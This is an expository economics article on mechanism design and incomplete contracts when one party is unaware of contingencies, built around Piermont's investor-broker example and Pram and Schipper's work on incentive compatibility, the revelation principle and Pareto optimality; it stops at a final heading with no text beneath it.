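# Incentive compatibility, Pareto optimality and the efficiency of contracts when contingencies are revealed as they arise

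## Contracts when not every contingency can be described

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how people with different interests commit themselves to a course of action. In its standard models, the parties can list every relevant circumstance before they sign. Real parties cannot do this. Often, one party also knows of circumstances that the other has never thought of, and stands to lose by mentioning them.

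A *mechanism* is a rule that turns what the parties reveal into a contract. Economists have asked whether some mechanism can get the better-aware party to reveal what it knows and then make good use of that information. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when no party gains by revealing less than it knows. A contract is *Pareto optimal* when no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the others. Some argue that if a mechanism is incentive compatible and the resulting contract is Pareto optimal, even an omniscient designer, meaning one aware of everything that any of the parties is aware of, would call the contract efficient. Whether that follows depends a good deal on which contracts count as available when nobody can describe them all.

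A *state* is one complete way things could turn out, as far as the deal is concerned, and Ω is the set of states. An *action* is something the contract can call for, such as buying an asset or digging a particular seam of coal, and *A* is the set of actions. A *contract* is a function from Ω to *A*, assigning an action to each state. With three actions, there are 3² = 9 possible contracts if there are two states and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 if there are ten. A *contingency* is a circumstance on which the terms could depend (formally, a set of states).

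### Why contracts are incomplete

A complete contract provides for everything that can ever happen. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, writes that actual contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, based a theory of the firm on those omissions. Suppose a publisher and a printer agree on a number of copies, and the publisher then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract has no clause about a second run, the decision belongs to whoever owns the press. Grossman and Hart call such powers residual rights of control, and they define ownership as holding these rights.

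Their other example is a power plant next to a coal mine. Impure coal fouls the boiler, but there are many possible impurities, and the parties may find it impossible to write a clause for each. Years later it becomes obvious that ash is the impurity that matters. In Hart's account, the mine may by then be entitled to deliver high-ash coal, and it can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal because the plant would otherwise have to haul coal from much further away.

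Grossman and Hart's explanation for the missing clause about ash is the cost of describing contingencies in advance. They imagine many states, each calling for its own kind of activity (different machines, say), so a full contract would need separate instructions for every one. The managers in the model do not lack any concepts, and they understand their prospects well enough to decide how much to invest. They also have the same information, so neither has anything to reveal to the other. Once the state arrives, both see what is relevant and can contract on it at no cost. Hart later admitted that turning this explanation into a formal argument is "not easy".

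### Unawareness, uncertainty and what a court can check

A party can also leave a contingency out of a contract because it never thought of that contingency. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, define unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and illustrate it with a building site near a railway station. A contractor remarks that the diggers may or may not hit an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The remark gives no information, since it is true whatever happens, but a client who had never thought of bombs may now want a clause about delays.

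Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, use much the same test, in which an uninformative statement can change someone's decision when a contingency is unforeseen. The test distinguishes being unaware of an event from assigning it probability zero. A person who assigns zero has considered the event and dismissed it, and sees no harm in leaving it out of a contract. Short-term contracts plainly have the advantage of covering a future that is easier to foresee, and they would not have it if "unforeseen" meant only "assigned probability zero".

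It also separates unawareness from ordinary uncertainty. Dekel and colleagues describe a basketball fan who does not know how Vancouver fared against Sacramento last season. He knows that he does not know, and could look it up. If the idea of the league setting up a team in Toulouse has never occurred to him, he does not know whether it will happen, and he does not know that he does not know. So there is nothing for him to look up. (They add that he need not be incapable of the thought. It is enough that he doesn't have it when he decides.)

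In contracting, being uncertain about a contingency is very different in practice from being unaware of it. A client who is uncertain about bombs can ask every bidder for a price, and can draw conclusions when a bidder says nothing. As Pram and Schipper point out, a client who is unaware of bombs cannot put the question in the tender, and the bidders may not find it in their interest to raise it.

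In part of the literature on incomplete contracts, both parties observe some fact but neither can prove it to a court. Dekel and colleagues call this "observable but unverifiable" uncertainty and note that it can look very similar to unawareness in a formal model, because in both cases the contract cannot depend on something that matters. However, the contractor can end the client's unawareness of bombs by mentioning them, while nothing either party says would enable a judge to measure a quality that only the parties can see. The theory of revelation concerns obstacles that disclosure can remove, and it assumes that once somebody has named a contingency, the parties can write it down and a court can enforce the clause.

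### Types: what a party can express

A party cannot write a contract that treats two states differently if it cannot tell them apart, or one that calls for an action it has never heard of. An *expressible contract* is one that a party can describe using the contingencies and actions it can name, and the party's *type* is the set of its expressible contracts.

Type *t′* is more expressive than type *t* when *t* is a proper subset of *t′*, so a party of type *t′* can write every contract that a party of type *t* can, and at least one more. Take two states, ω and ν, and three actions, α, β and γ. A party that knows all three actions but does not distinguish the states can write three constant contracts, one for each action. A party that also distinguishes the states can write all nine contracts, including those three, so its type is more expressive. Some types cannot be ranked this way. A party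 that distinguishes the states but has never heard of γ can write four contracts, including "α in ω, β in ν". The party limited to the three constant contracts cannot write that one, but it can write "γ always", which the other party cannot.

The definition does not specify why a contract is unavailable, and unawareness is the most natural explanation but not the only possible one. *Eliciting Awareness* (Piermont, 2023) started from unawareness and built types out of hypothetical state spaces. A decision maker who suspects that there is more to the problem cannot say what is missing, but can imagine, in very reduced form, finer descriptions that are consistent with what is already familiar. A finer description is consistent if the probabilities of its states add up to the probability of the coarse state they replace, and their payoffs average out to that state's payoff. Later drafts introduced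 the set-of-contracts definition, which drops most of this apparatus and allows for actions that a party has never heard of.

Pram and Schipper use "type" to mean something closer to a bid. In an example from their later extended abstract, *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025), one contractor knows of cost items *a* and *b* and puts them at 23 and 41. A rival knows of *b* and *c* and puts them at 38 and 29. Each list is a type at some level of awareness. Together the lists cover *a*, *b* and *c*, and this *pooled awareness* exceeds either contractor's own. After learning of *c*, the first contractor can extend the bid by adding a cost of 16 for it, which raises the total from 64 to 80. The costs of *a* and *b* stay the same because the contractor was unaware of *c* but not mistaken about *a* and *b*.

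### The investor and the broker

An example of Piermont's shows why a better-aware party might keep quiet. In the 2023 paper a politician is drafting environmental legislation, and a scientist knows of eventualities that the politician has not considered, such as methane escaping from melting permafrost. Later drafts give the parts to an investor and a broker. (Piermont's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the paper under a new title, *Iterated Revelation*, with an invitation from the *American Economic Review* to revise and resubmit it.)

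The investor is the *decision maker*, who chooses the contract, and the broker is the *expert*, who can reveal new contingencies. There are two equally likely states, ω and ν, and three assets to buy, α, β and γ. The investor's payoffs depend on the state:

| Investor | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| ν | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The broker's depend only on the asset, as a commission would:

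| Broker | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ν | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A contract names an asset for each state. Averaging over the two states gives the expected payoffs of all nine contracts, with the investor's first in each pair:

| | α in ν | β in ν | γ in ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α in ω** | (2, 0) | (5, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **β in ω** | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **γ in ω** | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | (1, 4) |

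At the start, only the broker distinguishes ω from ν. The investor can write only the three constant contracts, which lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. These are worth 2, 3 and 1 to the investor, who therefore picks β, giving payoffs of (3, 2).

Suppose the broker explains the difference between the states and leaves the investor free to choose. The investor can then choose any of the nine contracts, and the best for the investor is α in ω and β in ν, which pays (5, 1). The investor gains 2 and the broker loses 1, so a broker who anticipates this doesn't explain the difference, and the parties stay at (3, 2).

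The broker's silence is wasteful because a contract that buys γ in ω and β in ν pays (4, 3), which is better for both of them than always buying β. (The draft of March 2024 prints the improving contract as α in ω and γ in ν, but by its own table that contract pays only (2, 2).) The investor would gladly have promised the better contract in exchange for the broker's knowledge, but cannot mention ω and ν in a promise until the broker has spoken. By then, the investor no longer needs to offer anything and prefers the contract worth 5. The model does not allow a side payment that could make up the broker's loss, so any reward has to come through the choice of contract. This is why the mechanisms that solve the problem restrict what the investor may do after a revelation.

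The example generously assumes that the investor, who cannot tell the states apart, still values each asset at its true average across them. Dekel and colleagues show how strong this assumption is with an investment in Haiti that pays 10 if there is no revolution and loses 100 if there is one. The models they survey represent its worth to someone who has thought about the weather but never about revolutions in several ways, including as the value if no revolution occurs and as the whole set of possible outcomes. Piermont instead assigns the decision maker the correct average. The investor therefore never misjudges a contract they can write, and the whole loss in the example comes from the contracts they cannot write. In practice, people who overlook a contingency will often get the average wrong too, and the model leaves out that harm.

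### Who the designer is

Writers on these problems use "designer" for three quite different figures, and confusing them makes it easy to misread the claim about omniscience.

Piermont's mechanism designer, the third party who runs the mechanism, has unlimited power to commit, but in the later drafts cannot describe any contract without help and has to work with what the players reveal. In the example of the investor and the broker, such a designer could not name the contract worth (4, 3) until the broker had drawn the distinction between the states. Pram and Schipper likewise assume a planner who has no relevant awareness of her own and may be unable to tell the parties in advance which outcome will follow from which reports. She can still commit to a general property, for instance that the outcome will be efficient given whatever is revealed, and Pram and Schipper suggest that a court could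 check afterwards whether she had kept her word.

The *omniscient designer* is an imagined evaluator who is aware of everything that at least one of the agents is aware of. It plays no part in making the contract, but judges afterward whether the agents could have done better. In the example of the investor and the broker, the evaluator sees all nine contracts and faults the choice of β in both states, because both parties would be better off with γ in ω and β in ν. However, the designer is not fully omniscient. If a third state mattered but neither the investor nor the broker had ever thought of it, the designer would not have thought of it either, and would not object to a contract that ignored it.

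Finally, the person who designs the contract may be one of the parties to it, and may be aware of more than the others. Pram and Schipper contrast their planner with the seller in an auction model by Li and Schipper. That seller is aware of everything from the outset and decides whether to tell the bidders about characteristics they have overlooked. Bidders who remain unaware misjudge their chance of winning and the price they would pay, so the seller can profit by charging them a higher entry fee. This designer may know as much as the omniscient one, but has a stake in the outcome and therefore a reason to withhold information from the other parties.

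## Incentive compatibility when contingencies can be hidden but not invented

### The ordinary requirement

In standard theory, a participant's type is their private information, such as how much a painting is worth to them. A mechanism is incentive compatible when no participant can gain by misreporting their type. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) defines a stricter version, in which reporting truthfully is a best response whatever the other participants do.

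The textbook case of incentive compatibility is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating their value. Bidding more than the item is worth to the bidder wins extra auctions only when the price is above that value, and bidding less loses only auctions the bidder would have been glad to win.

When a bidder is unaware of a contingency, a second-price auction can allocate an object inefficiently even if nobody lies about a value. In an example from Pram and Schipper, one bidder values an object at 2. A rival thinks it is worth 1, but would value it at 3 after considering a contingency that only the first bidder knows about. If both bid what they believe, the first bidder wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If the first bidder mentions the contingency, the rival bids 3 and wins, and the first bidder gains nothing. So the first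 bidder keeps quiet and wins the object, although the rival would value it more if aware of the contingency.

Incentive compatibility therefore has to cover leaving contingencies out as well as misstating them. Pram and Schipper write that awareness "can be hidden but not exaggerated". A broker who knows about exchange-rate risk can act like one who doesn't, but a broker who has never thought of it cannot describe a contract that depends on it. Naming a contingency proves that you are aware of it, but nobody can prove that they have nothing more to name.

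(Real experts do sometimes exaggerate, for instance by talking up a risk that hardly matters. The models exclude this by assumption. In Piermont's, the investor values every contract correctly as soon as the broker has described it, so a broker gains nothing by dressing up a trivial distinction as an important one.)

### Two inequalities

Piermont (2024), in *Iterated Revelation*, writes the requirement as one inequality for each party. Let *d* be the decision maker's type and *e* the expert's, with *d* ⊆ *e* because the expert can express everything the decision maker can. The mechanism *M* turns the two types into a contract *M*(*d*, *e*). Let *V* be the decision maker's expected payoff from a contract and *W* the expert's. Then, for every such pair of types:

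- Decision maker: *V*(*M*(*d*, *e*)) ≥ *V*(*M*(*d′*, *e*)) for every *d′* ⊆ *d*.
- Expert: *W*(*M*(*d*, *e*)) ≥ *W*(*M*(*d*, *e′*)) for every *e′* ⊆ *e*.

The ordinary definition would compare each type with every other type. Here the comparison covers only subsets, meaning the less expressive types that a party can imitate. (The expert's pretended type must still include *d*, since everyone knows that the expert is the more expressive party.)

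Now hold the decision maker's type fixed, and let *f*(*t*) be the contract that results when the expert's type is *t*. The expert's inequality becomes a condition that Piermont calls monotonicity:

*t′* ⊆ *t* implies *W*(*f*(*t′*)) ≤ *W*(*f*(*t*)).

In words, the expert's payoff never falls as she reveals more.

In the example of the investor and the broker, if the broker has nothing to reveal, the investor buys β in both states, and the payoffs are 3 for the investor and 2 for the broker. If full revelation led to the investor's favourite contract, with payoffs (5, 1), the broker would be worse off than with nothing to reveal, so the rule would not be monotone. If it led to the contract with payoffs (4, 3), the broker's payoff would rise from 2 to 3, and the rule would be monotone.

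Monotonicity is easy to satisfy. Six of the nine contracts give the broker at least 2, and monotonicity allows any of them after full revelation, including "β in ω, γ in ν", which is worth nothing to the investor. It also allows a rule that ignores the broker and always buys β. Incentive compatibility ensures that the broker has no reason to hide anything, but not that the information revealed is used well.

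Monotonicity is also a property of the whole rule, so we can't test a single contract for it in isolation. The investor could make (5, 1) incentive compatible by threatening to buy α if the broker says nothing. A silent broker would then get 0, and speaking up would raise that to 1. But if the broker really has nothing to reveal, the investor has to buy α, worth 2, instead of β, worth 3.

The mechanism can give the broker 3 for revealing the distinction only because a broker who doesn't know it cannot pretend to. The broker's payoff from a given contract does not depend on the broker's type, so if every type could pose as every other, incentive compatibility would require all types to get the same payoff. The broker would then have to get 2 with or without the revelation. Three contracts pay the broker exactly 2, and they are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the investor, so nothing would improve on always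 buying β.

It may seem odd that the decision maker needs an inequality too, but he can also gain by playing dumb. Suppose the broker reveals everything at once, and the investor then takes the best contract that leaves the broker no worse off than the investor's own initial choice would have. An investor who admits to knowing all three assets would initially choose β, which guarantees the broker 2, and ends up with (4, 3). An investor who pretends never to have heard of β would initially choose α, which guarantees the broker nothing, and ends up with (5, 1). Pretending is worth 5 instead of 4. (This rule fails the broker's inequality as well. Facing an investor who seems to know only α and γ, a broker who mentions β but keeps quiet about the exchange rate gets 2 instead of 1.)

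### Partial verifiability and the revelation principle

One-sided misreporting is also common in settings without unforeseen contingencies. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, mention job applicants, who can understate their skill but not overstate it because a proficiency test would expose them, and taxpayers, who can understate their wealth but cannot claim wealth that their accounts don't show. Misreporting is also one-sided when a party can withhold documents but not forge them. But a document changes what the other side believes about the facts, whereas naming a contingency changes which contracts the other side can write.

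Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied the general problem, in which the messages a party can send depend on the truth. They asked when the *revelation principle* still holds. Under this principle, if some institution can bring about an outcome, a designer can do so too by asking all the participants for their types and making it in their interest to answer honestly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version to Gibbard in 1973, and explains that the principle let researchers solve otherwise intractable design problems. They could look for the best mechanism among the simple ones that ask for types, and then translate it back into a realistic institution.

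The principle can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose cheese comes in three grades, and a cheesemaker can pass off any cheese as one grade better than it is, but not two. A buyer wants to pay a premium for grades 2 and 3 but not for grade 1. If the buyer pays the premium on anything labelled 2 or 3, makers of grade 1 label their cheese 2 and collect it. If the buyer pays it only on cheese labelled 3, makers of grade 2 label their cheese 3 and collect it, while makers of grade 1 cannot. The second rule gives the buyer the intended result, but only because makers of grade 2 lie, and no mechanism with honest labelling would achieve it.

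The trouble arises because grade 1 can pass for 2, and 2 can pass for 3, but 1 cannot pass for 3. Green and Laffont's nested range condition rules this out by requiring that if A can pose as B and B can pose as C, then A can pose as C. Wittman (2001) and a co-author suggested that the condition may be too restrictive for economic applications, and studied mechanisms in which some participants do not tell the truth. Pram and Schipper cite Green and Laffont, Bull and Watson (2007), and Deneckere and Severinov (2008) as warning that the revelation principle may fail when the available messages depend on the type.

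Hiding what one can express leaves no such gaps. A broker who can imitate a less expressive one can also imitate anyone that broker could, because a subset of a subset is a subset. The revelation principle follows. In any procedure that relies on voluntary disclosure, a more expressive expert can say anything that a less expressive one can, so if every type of expert does what suits her best, the more expressive one ends up at least as well off. The resulting rule is therefore monotone, and full revelation is a best response to it. Piermont also proves the converse, that every monotone rule has a mechanism that achieves it. Pram and Schipper report proving a revelation principle in a separate note for their setting, which has several agents and payments.

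In the ordinary theory, a designer can publish the whole rule in advance and then collect the reports. Here nobody can publish *f* in advance, because only the expert can describe *f*(*t*) until she has revealed *t*. Piermont stresses that this has nothing to do with commitment or incentives. So economists can still use the revelation principle to determine which outcomes are possible, but not as a procedure for reaching them.

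### What payments change

Monotonicity restricts Piermont's mechanisms because they can reward the parties only through the choice of contract. When the parties can also pay each other, their ability to hide contingencies but not invent them leaves the designer with few constraints.

In Krähmer and Strausz's main case, a supplier can overstate its costs but not understate them, and they treat the reverse case as its mirror image. Suppose a supplier's cost per unit is either 1 or 3, and the buyer wants one unit from a low-cost supplier and two from a high-cost one. The buyer pays *p* for one unit and *q* for two. A low-cost supplier is honest if *p* − 1 ≥ *q* − 2, that is, if *p* is at least *q* − 1. A high-cost supplier is honest if *q* − 6 ≥ *p* − 3, that is, if *p* is at most *q* − 3. No payments satisfy both conditions. But if a high-cost supplier cannot pose as a low-cost one, the second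 condition is unnecessary, and the buyer can set *q* = 6 and *p* = 5.

Krähmer and Strausz show that, in general, a designer who can use payments can implement any rule for who produces how much when misreporting is one-sided. The designer pays each type much more than the types it could imitate. Ordinarily those other types would then want to imitate the well-paid one, but here they cannot. This costs the designer money. In the example, the cheap supplier has to earn at least 4 above its costs, because it could earn 4 by posing as expensive. When ordinary two-way constraints apply and costs vary continuously, the production rule determines exactly how such profits change from one type to the next, whereas one-sided constraints only set a minimum.

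Pram and Schipper rely on the same asymmetry, but in their model it applies to only part of a report. A contractor that knows foundations will cost 23 can claim 20 or 30, but it cannot price an item it has never thought of. When one bidder mentions a new contingency, the other bidders' valuations change, so each valuation depends on what the others know. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) showed that efficient mechanisms are generically impossible when valuations depend on one another in this way. Pram and Schipper avoid that result because valuations in their model depend on one another only through awareness, which agents can only understate. Payments that rise steeply enough with the awareness an agent reports make hiding it unprofitable.

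### Why silence gives nothing away

A well-known argument, which goes back to Milgrom (1981), is that people who can hide evidence but not fake it will end up disclosing it. Suppose a product has quality 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and the seller can either prove the quality or say nothing. A buyer who hears nothing offers the average, 2, so a seller with quality 3 proves it. Silence now indicates quality 1 or 2, so the buyer's offer for an unproven product falls to 1.5, and a seller with quality 2 proves it too. Only a seller with quality 1 stays silent, and the buyer can infer the quality from the silence. This requires the buyer to be suspicious of silence, but it needs no special mechanism.

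This doesn't always work, so the broker may still need to be rewarded for speaking. Each step uses the buyer's list of possible qualities, and as Pram and Schipper note, a buyer can draw inferences from silence only about possibilities she is aware of. A client who has never thought of unexploded bombs sees nothing unusual in a bid that doesn't mention them, so the contractor loses nothing by leaving them out.

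A client might also suspect that something is missing without being able to say what. The buyer in Milgrom's argument knows how far to cut the offer because there are definite qualities to average over, but this client has no such list. The client can still punish any silence, like the investor who threatens to buy α, but this hurts the client whenever the other side has told everything it knows.

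If one bidder mentions bombs, however, the usual reasoning can apply again, because the client can then question all the others about them. The difficulty is getting a bidder to mention them first.

### Best against which types, and at what point

Piermont's inequalities apply to every pair of types, so telling the truth must be best for each party whatever the other party's type is. The condition is *ex post* in the sense that a party who later learned the other's type would not regret its own report. Payoffs are still averages over the states, so the condition does not assume that the parties know which state has occurred. Under the contract worth (4, 3), for example, the broker earns 4 if the state is ω and 2 if it is ν.

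A weaker definition would require only that telling the truth is best for each party on average, given what that party believes about the other. The decision maker would then need beliefs about how likely the expert is to reveal things the decision maker has never conceived of. Piermont reasonably doubts that people can make such fine judgements, and his definition does not require them.

Pram and Schipper also avoid relying on beliefs, but their mechanisms run over several stages. A dominant strategy is ordinarily a complete plan chosen at the start, and a contractor who has never thought of cost item *c* cannot plan for a mediator announcing *c* to everyone. Pram and Schipper therefore use *conditional dominance*, which requires that whenever an agent has to report, continuing truthfully is at least as good for that agent as any other way of continuing, whatever the others do, as far as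 the agent can anticipate at that point.

The contractor in the earlier example starts out knowing only of items *a* and *b*. At the first stage, the contractor can imagine only rivals who know of *a* and *b* or less, and honesty must be the best choice against all of them. The mediator then pools the reports and announces that the job involves *a*, *b* and *c*. The contractor cannot change the first two figures but has to add one for *c*. From then on, honesty must again be the best choice, now against rivals who may know of *c* as well.

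This is more demanding than Piermont's definition because it applies at every stage of play, but less demanding because an agent's ignorance limits which possibilities count. A contractor can be honest with good reason at every stage and still, once *c* has come up, regret having entered.

Piermont's requirement, by contrast, covers types of expert that the decision maker cannot imagine. This guarantee is stronger, but the decision maker would struggle to check it because it concerns contracts he cannot yet describe. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* points out that participants in real mechanisms often fail to recognise that honesty is in their interest, and may distrust a designer who tells them so, and unawareness probably makes that worse.

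### Ties and unique outcomes

All the inequalities so far are weak, so they allow a party to be indifferent between revealing and keeping quiet. Piermont gives a minimal example. The decision maker can express only one contract, worth (0, 0). The expert can express one more, worth (1, 0). A mechanism that picks the new contract after revelation is incentive compatible, because the expert gets 0 either way. But she has no reason to speak, and if she doesn't, the decision maker gets 0 instead of 1. Outside the model, if explaining the new contract took even slight effort, that would probably keep her quiet.

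*Strong incentive compatibility* deals with this. If revealing less would change the contract, it must leave the party that does so strictly worse off. For the expert, this means that whenever *e′* ⊆ *e* and *M*(*d*, *e′*) differs from *M*(*d*, *e*),

*W*(*M*(*d*, *e*)) > *W*(*M*(*d*, *e′*)).

The same applies to the decision maker, with *V* in place of *W*. Indifference is still allowed when hiding a contingency would not change the contract, since hiding it then does no harm.

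In the example with payoffs of (0, 0) and (1, 0), no mechanism can be both strongly incentive compatible and Pareto optimal, because Pareto optimality requires the new contract and the expert is indifferent to it. If money were available, the decision maker could easily solve this by giving the expert a small part of the gain. Otherwise, somebody has to be able to describe a contract that shares the gain.

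Piermont's sufficient condition for a unique outcome is that such a contract always exists. Suppose one type is at least as expressive as a second, and can write a contract that is at least as good for both parties as some different contract the second can write. The first type must then also be able to write a contract that is strictly better for both parties than the second type's contract. The example fails this condition because the contract worth (1, 0) is at least as good for both parties as the one worth (0, 0), but no available contract is strictly better for both. The condition would hold if the expert could also express a contract worth (½, ½), and anyone who knew of the contract worth (1, 0) knew of this one too.

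Under this condition, Piermont proves that a particular mechanism is strongly incentive compatible. It gives the expert her favourite among all the revealed contracts that leave the decision maker at least as well off as he would be choosing alone. The condition ensures that she has only one favourite. If she had two, one of them would be at least as good for both parties as the other. The condition implies that both parties would then strictly prefer some third contract to that other one, which therefore could not be one of her favourites. Because she has a single favourite, any concealment that changes the contract leaves her worse off.

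The investor and the broker meet the condition if the only possible types are the one with three constant contracts and the one with all nine. Choosing alone, the investor gets 3 from β. Three contracts give the investor at least 3, with payoffs to the investor and the broker of (3, 2), (5, 1) and (4, 3), and the broker strictly prefers the last.

Piermont notes that the condition is stronger than necessary. For example, it excludes any case where each party gets the same payoff from two different Pareto-optimal contracts, even though the parties would hardly care which they got. He leaves open exactly when a mechanism can guarantee a unique outcome.

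## Ex-post Pareto optimality: which alternatives count, and when

Incentive compatibility alone permits a rule that ignores the broker and always buys β. Pareto optimality excludes that rule, because it wastes whatever the broker reveals. Say that one contract *dominates* another if it is at least as good for both parties and better for one of them. In Piermont's definition, a mechanism *M* is Pareto optimal if, for every pair of types with *d* ⊆ *e*, no contract *c* in *e* satisfies both

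*V*(*c*) ≥ *V*(*M*(*d*, *e*)) and *W*(*c*) ≥ *W*(*M*(*d*, *e*)),

with at least one of the inequalities strict.

The test therefore applies separately to each pair of types, and compares the contract the mechanism picks with every contract the expert can express. When *e* is finite, some contract always passes. For example, the decision maker's favourite passes if he settles any tie in the expert's favour. Pareto optimality alone is easy to achieve, and it does not determine how the parties share the gains.

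### Which contracts count as alternatives

Among the three constant contracts, α is worth (2, 0), β is worth (3, 2) and γ is worth (1, 4). Both parties prefer β to α, but they disagree about β and γ. If the broker cannot tell the states apart, always buying β is Pareto optimal, and so is always buying γ. If the broker can tell ω and ν apart, there are six more contracts to compare. One of them, buying γ in ω and β in ν, is worth (4, 3). Both parties prefer it to always buying β, which is therefore no longer Pareto optimal, even though its value to them hasn't changed. Always buying γ is still Pareto optimal, since no other contract is worth as much as 4 to the broker.

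If one contract dominates another, adding further alternatives cannot change that. New contingencies can therefore end a contract's optimality but never restore it.

The definition takes the alternatives from *e*, the expert's type. If it took them from *d*, the investor could listen to the broker's whole explanation, buy β anyway and still meet the standard. Contracts outside *e* do not count, whatever the reason for their absence. Besides missing concepts, Piermont mentions contracts that the law will not enforce and contracts that nobody has the technology to carry out, such as high-frequency trading before computers. If the law prohibited contracts tied to the exchange rate, always buying β would be Pareto optimal even with a broker who understood exchange rates perfectly.

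Lotteries are also missing from *e*. Suppose the investor could toss a coin between α and γ in ω, and buy β in ν. On average this pays (4.5, 2). The investor prefers it to the contract worth (4, 3), and the broker does no worse than under constant β. So allowing lotteries would let the investor keep more of the gain from the broker's knowledge.

In Piermont's model, a revelation only adds contracts and never changes the value of a contract the parties could already describe. He notes that this excludes new ideas that overturn what the decision maker already understands. In Pram and Schipper's more permissive model, growing awareness can remove alternatives, because the parties may discover that an outcome is infeasible. It can also change an outcome's value, and therefore which outcome is efficient, as when the rival in their auction example learns of the hidden contingency.

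### After the types, before the state

"Ex post" means "after the fact", but writers differ about which fact they mean. In Piermont's definitions of Pareto optimality and incentive compatibility, it means after the types are revealed, and payoffs are still averages over the states. In *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) call a judgement *ex ante* if it is made before the state is known and *ex post* if it is made afterwards. As far as the state is concerned, Piermont's ex-post Pareto optimality is therefore ex-ante efficiency in their vocabulary.

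The two moments can give different verdicts. Here are three contracts, with the investor's payoff first in each pair:

| Contract | If ω occurs | If ν occurs | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| α in ω, γ in ν | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |
| γ in ω, β in ν | (2, 4) | (6, 2) | (4, 3) |
| β in both | (0, 2) | (6, 2) | (3, 2) |

If the contract buys α in ω and γ in ν, any change within a single state hurts one of the parties, because no other asset pays the investor as much as α in ω or the broker as much as γ in ν. But before the state is known, both would gladly switch to the contract worth (4, 3). The investor gives up 2 in ω for an extra 6 in ν, and the broker gives up 2 in ν for an extra 4 in ω. If they waited to see the state, the party who loses in that state would refuse to switch.

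Constant β fails in a more basic way. In ω, buying γ instead would raise the investor's payoff from 0 to 2 and the broker's from 2 to 4, so even someone who already knows that the state is ω would consider the contract wasteful.

Arieli and colleagues explain how the two standards are related. A contract is efficient state by state if, in every state, its action maximises some weighted sum of the parties' payoffs, and the weights may differ from state to state. It is efficient in expectation only if a single set of positive weights supports the action in every state. Give the investor's payoff a weight of 1 and the broker's a weight of λ. In ω, α scores 4 and γ scores 2 + 4λ, so choosing α requires λ to be at most ½. In ν, β scores 6 + 2λ and γ scores 4λ, so choosing γ requires λ to be at least 3. No weight meets both requirements, which is why buying α in ω and γ in ν is inefficient. The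 same calculation picks out the efficient contracts:

- If λ is below ½, the best contract is α in ω and β in ν, worth (5, 1).
- If λ is between ½ and 3, it is γ in ω and β in ν, worth (4, 3).
- If λ is above 3, it is γ in both, worth (1, 4).

A coin toss between α and γ in ω is efficient only at λ = ½, where they score the same, and a toss between β and γ in ν only at λ = 3. Since λ can't be both, a contract that tosses a coin in both states is inefficient. With fair coins it pays (3, 2.5), less than (4, 3) for both parties. Arieli and colleagues prove more generally that, with finitely many states and barring coincidences in the payoffs, the number of actions an efficient rule uses, summed over states, must be smaller than the number of players plus the number of states.

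Their theory lets the parties randomise, and without lotteries the probabilities of the states also matter. Suppose ν had a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Buying α in ω and γ in ν would then be worth (0.8, 3.2), and none of the other eight contracts would dominate it. But a coin toss between γ in ω and β in ν, worth (5.2, 2.4), and γ in both states, worth (0.4, 4), would be worth (2.8, 3.2) and so would dominate it. Buying α in ω and γ in ν would still satisfy Piermont's definition, which compares only definite contracts.

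Arieli and colleagues also show that efficiency in expectation implies efficiency in each state. The proof changes the action in one state and keeps the actions in the others fixed, which a party who cannot tell the states apart cannot do. Constant β is Pareto optimal among the constant contracts even though γ is better for both parties in ω. When the parties' language is limited, a contract can therefore be the best they can write and still be wasteful in a particular state.

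### The largest sum

Pareto optimality does not choose among the contracts worth (5, 1), (4, 3) and (1, 4). Pram and Schipper use a stricter yardstick, *utilitarian ex-post efficiency*, under which the outcome must have the largest total value. Write *f*(*t*) for the outcome when the agents' types are *t*, and *vᵢ*(*x*, *tᵢ*) for what outcome *x* is worth to agent *i* in money. At every awareness level, and for all types at that level, the outcome has to satisfy

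Σ *vᵢ*(*f*(*t*), *tᵢ*) ≥ Σ *vᵢ*(*x*, *tᵢ*) for every outcome *x* available at that level.

The three contracts have sums of 6, 7 and 5, so only the one worth (4, 3) qualifies.

The case for using the sum depends on agents being able to pay each other. In Pram and Schipper's model, an agent's utility is the value of the outcome plus any payment received, so a payment moves utility from one agent to another without loss. Unless a contract already has the largest sum, both agents can gain by switching to one that does and arranging a suitable payment. If the investor and the broker started from (5, 1), they could switch to the contract worth (4, 3) and have the broker pay the investor 1.5, which would leave them with (5.5, 1.5). If they started from (1, 4), they could make the same switch and have the investor pay the broker 2, which would leave them with (2, 5).

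Without payments, the sum means much less because it depends on the units in which the analyst measures each party's payoff. Multiplying all the investor's payoffs by three doesn't change what the investor would choose, and the same three contracts remain Pareto optimal. But their sums become 16, 15 and 7, so the contract originally worth (5, 1) now has the highest sum. Piermont's model has no payments, so he has good reason to use Pareto optimality alone.

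Pram and Schipper's sum also leaves out payments. If a mechanism collects more than it pays out, the agents may end up with less than the outcome is worth to them, even though the outcome maximizes the sum. Pram and Schipper treat budget balance as a separate property.

### Judging rules by what the parties know

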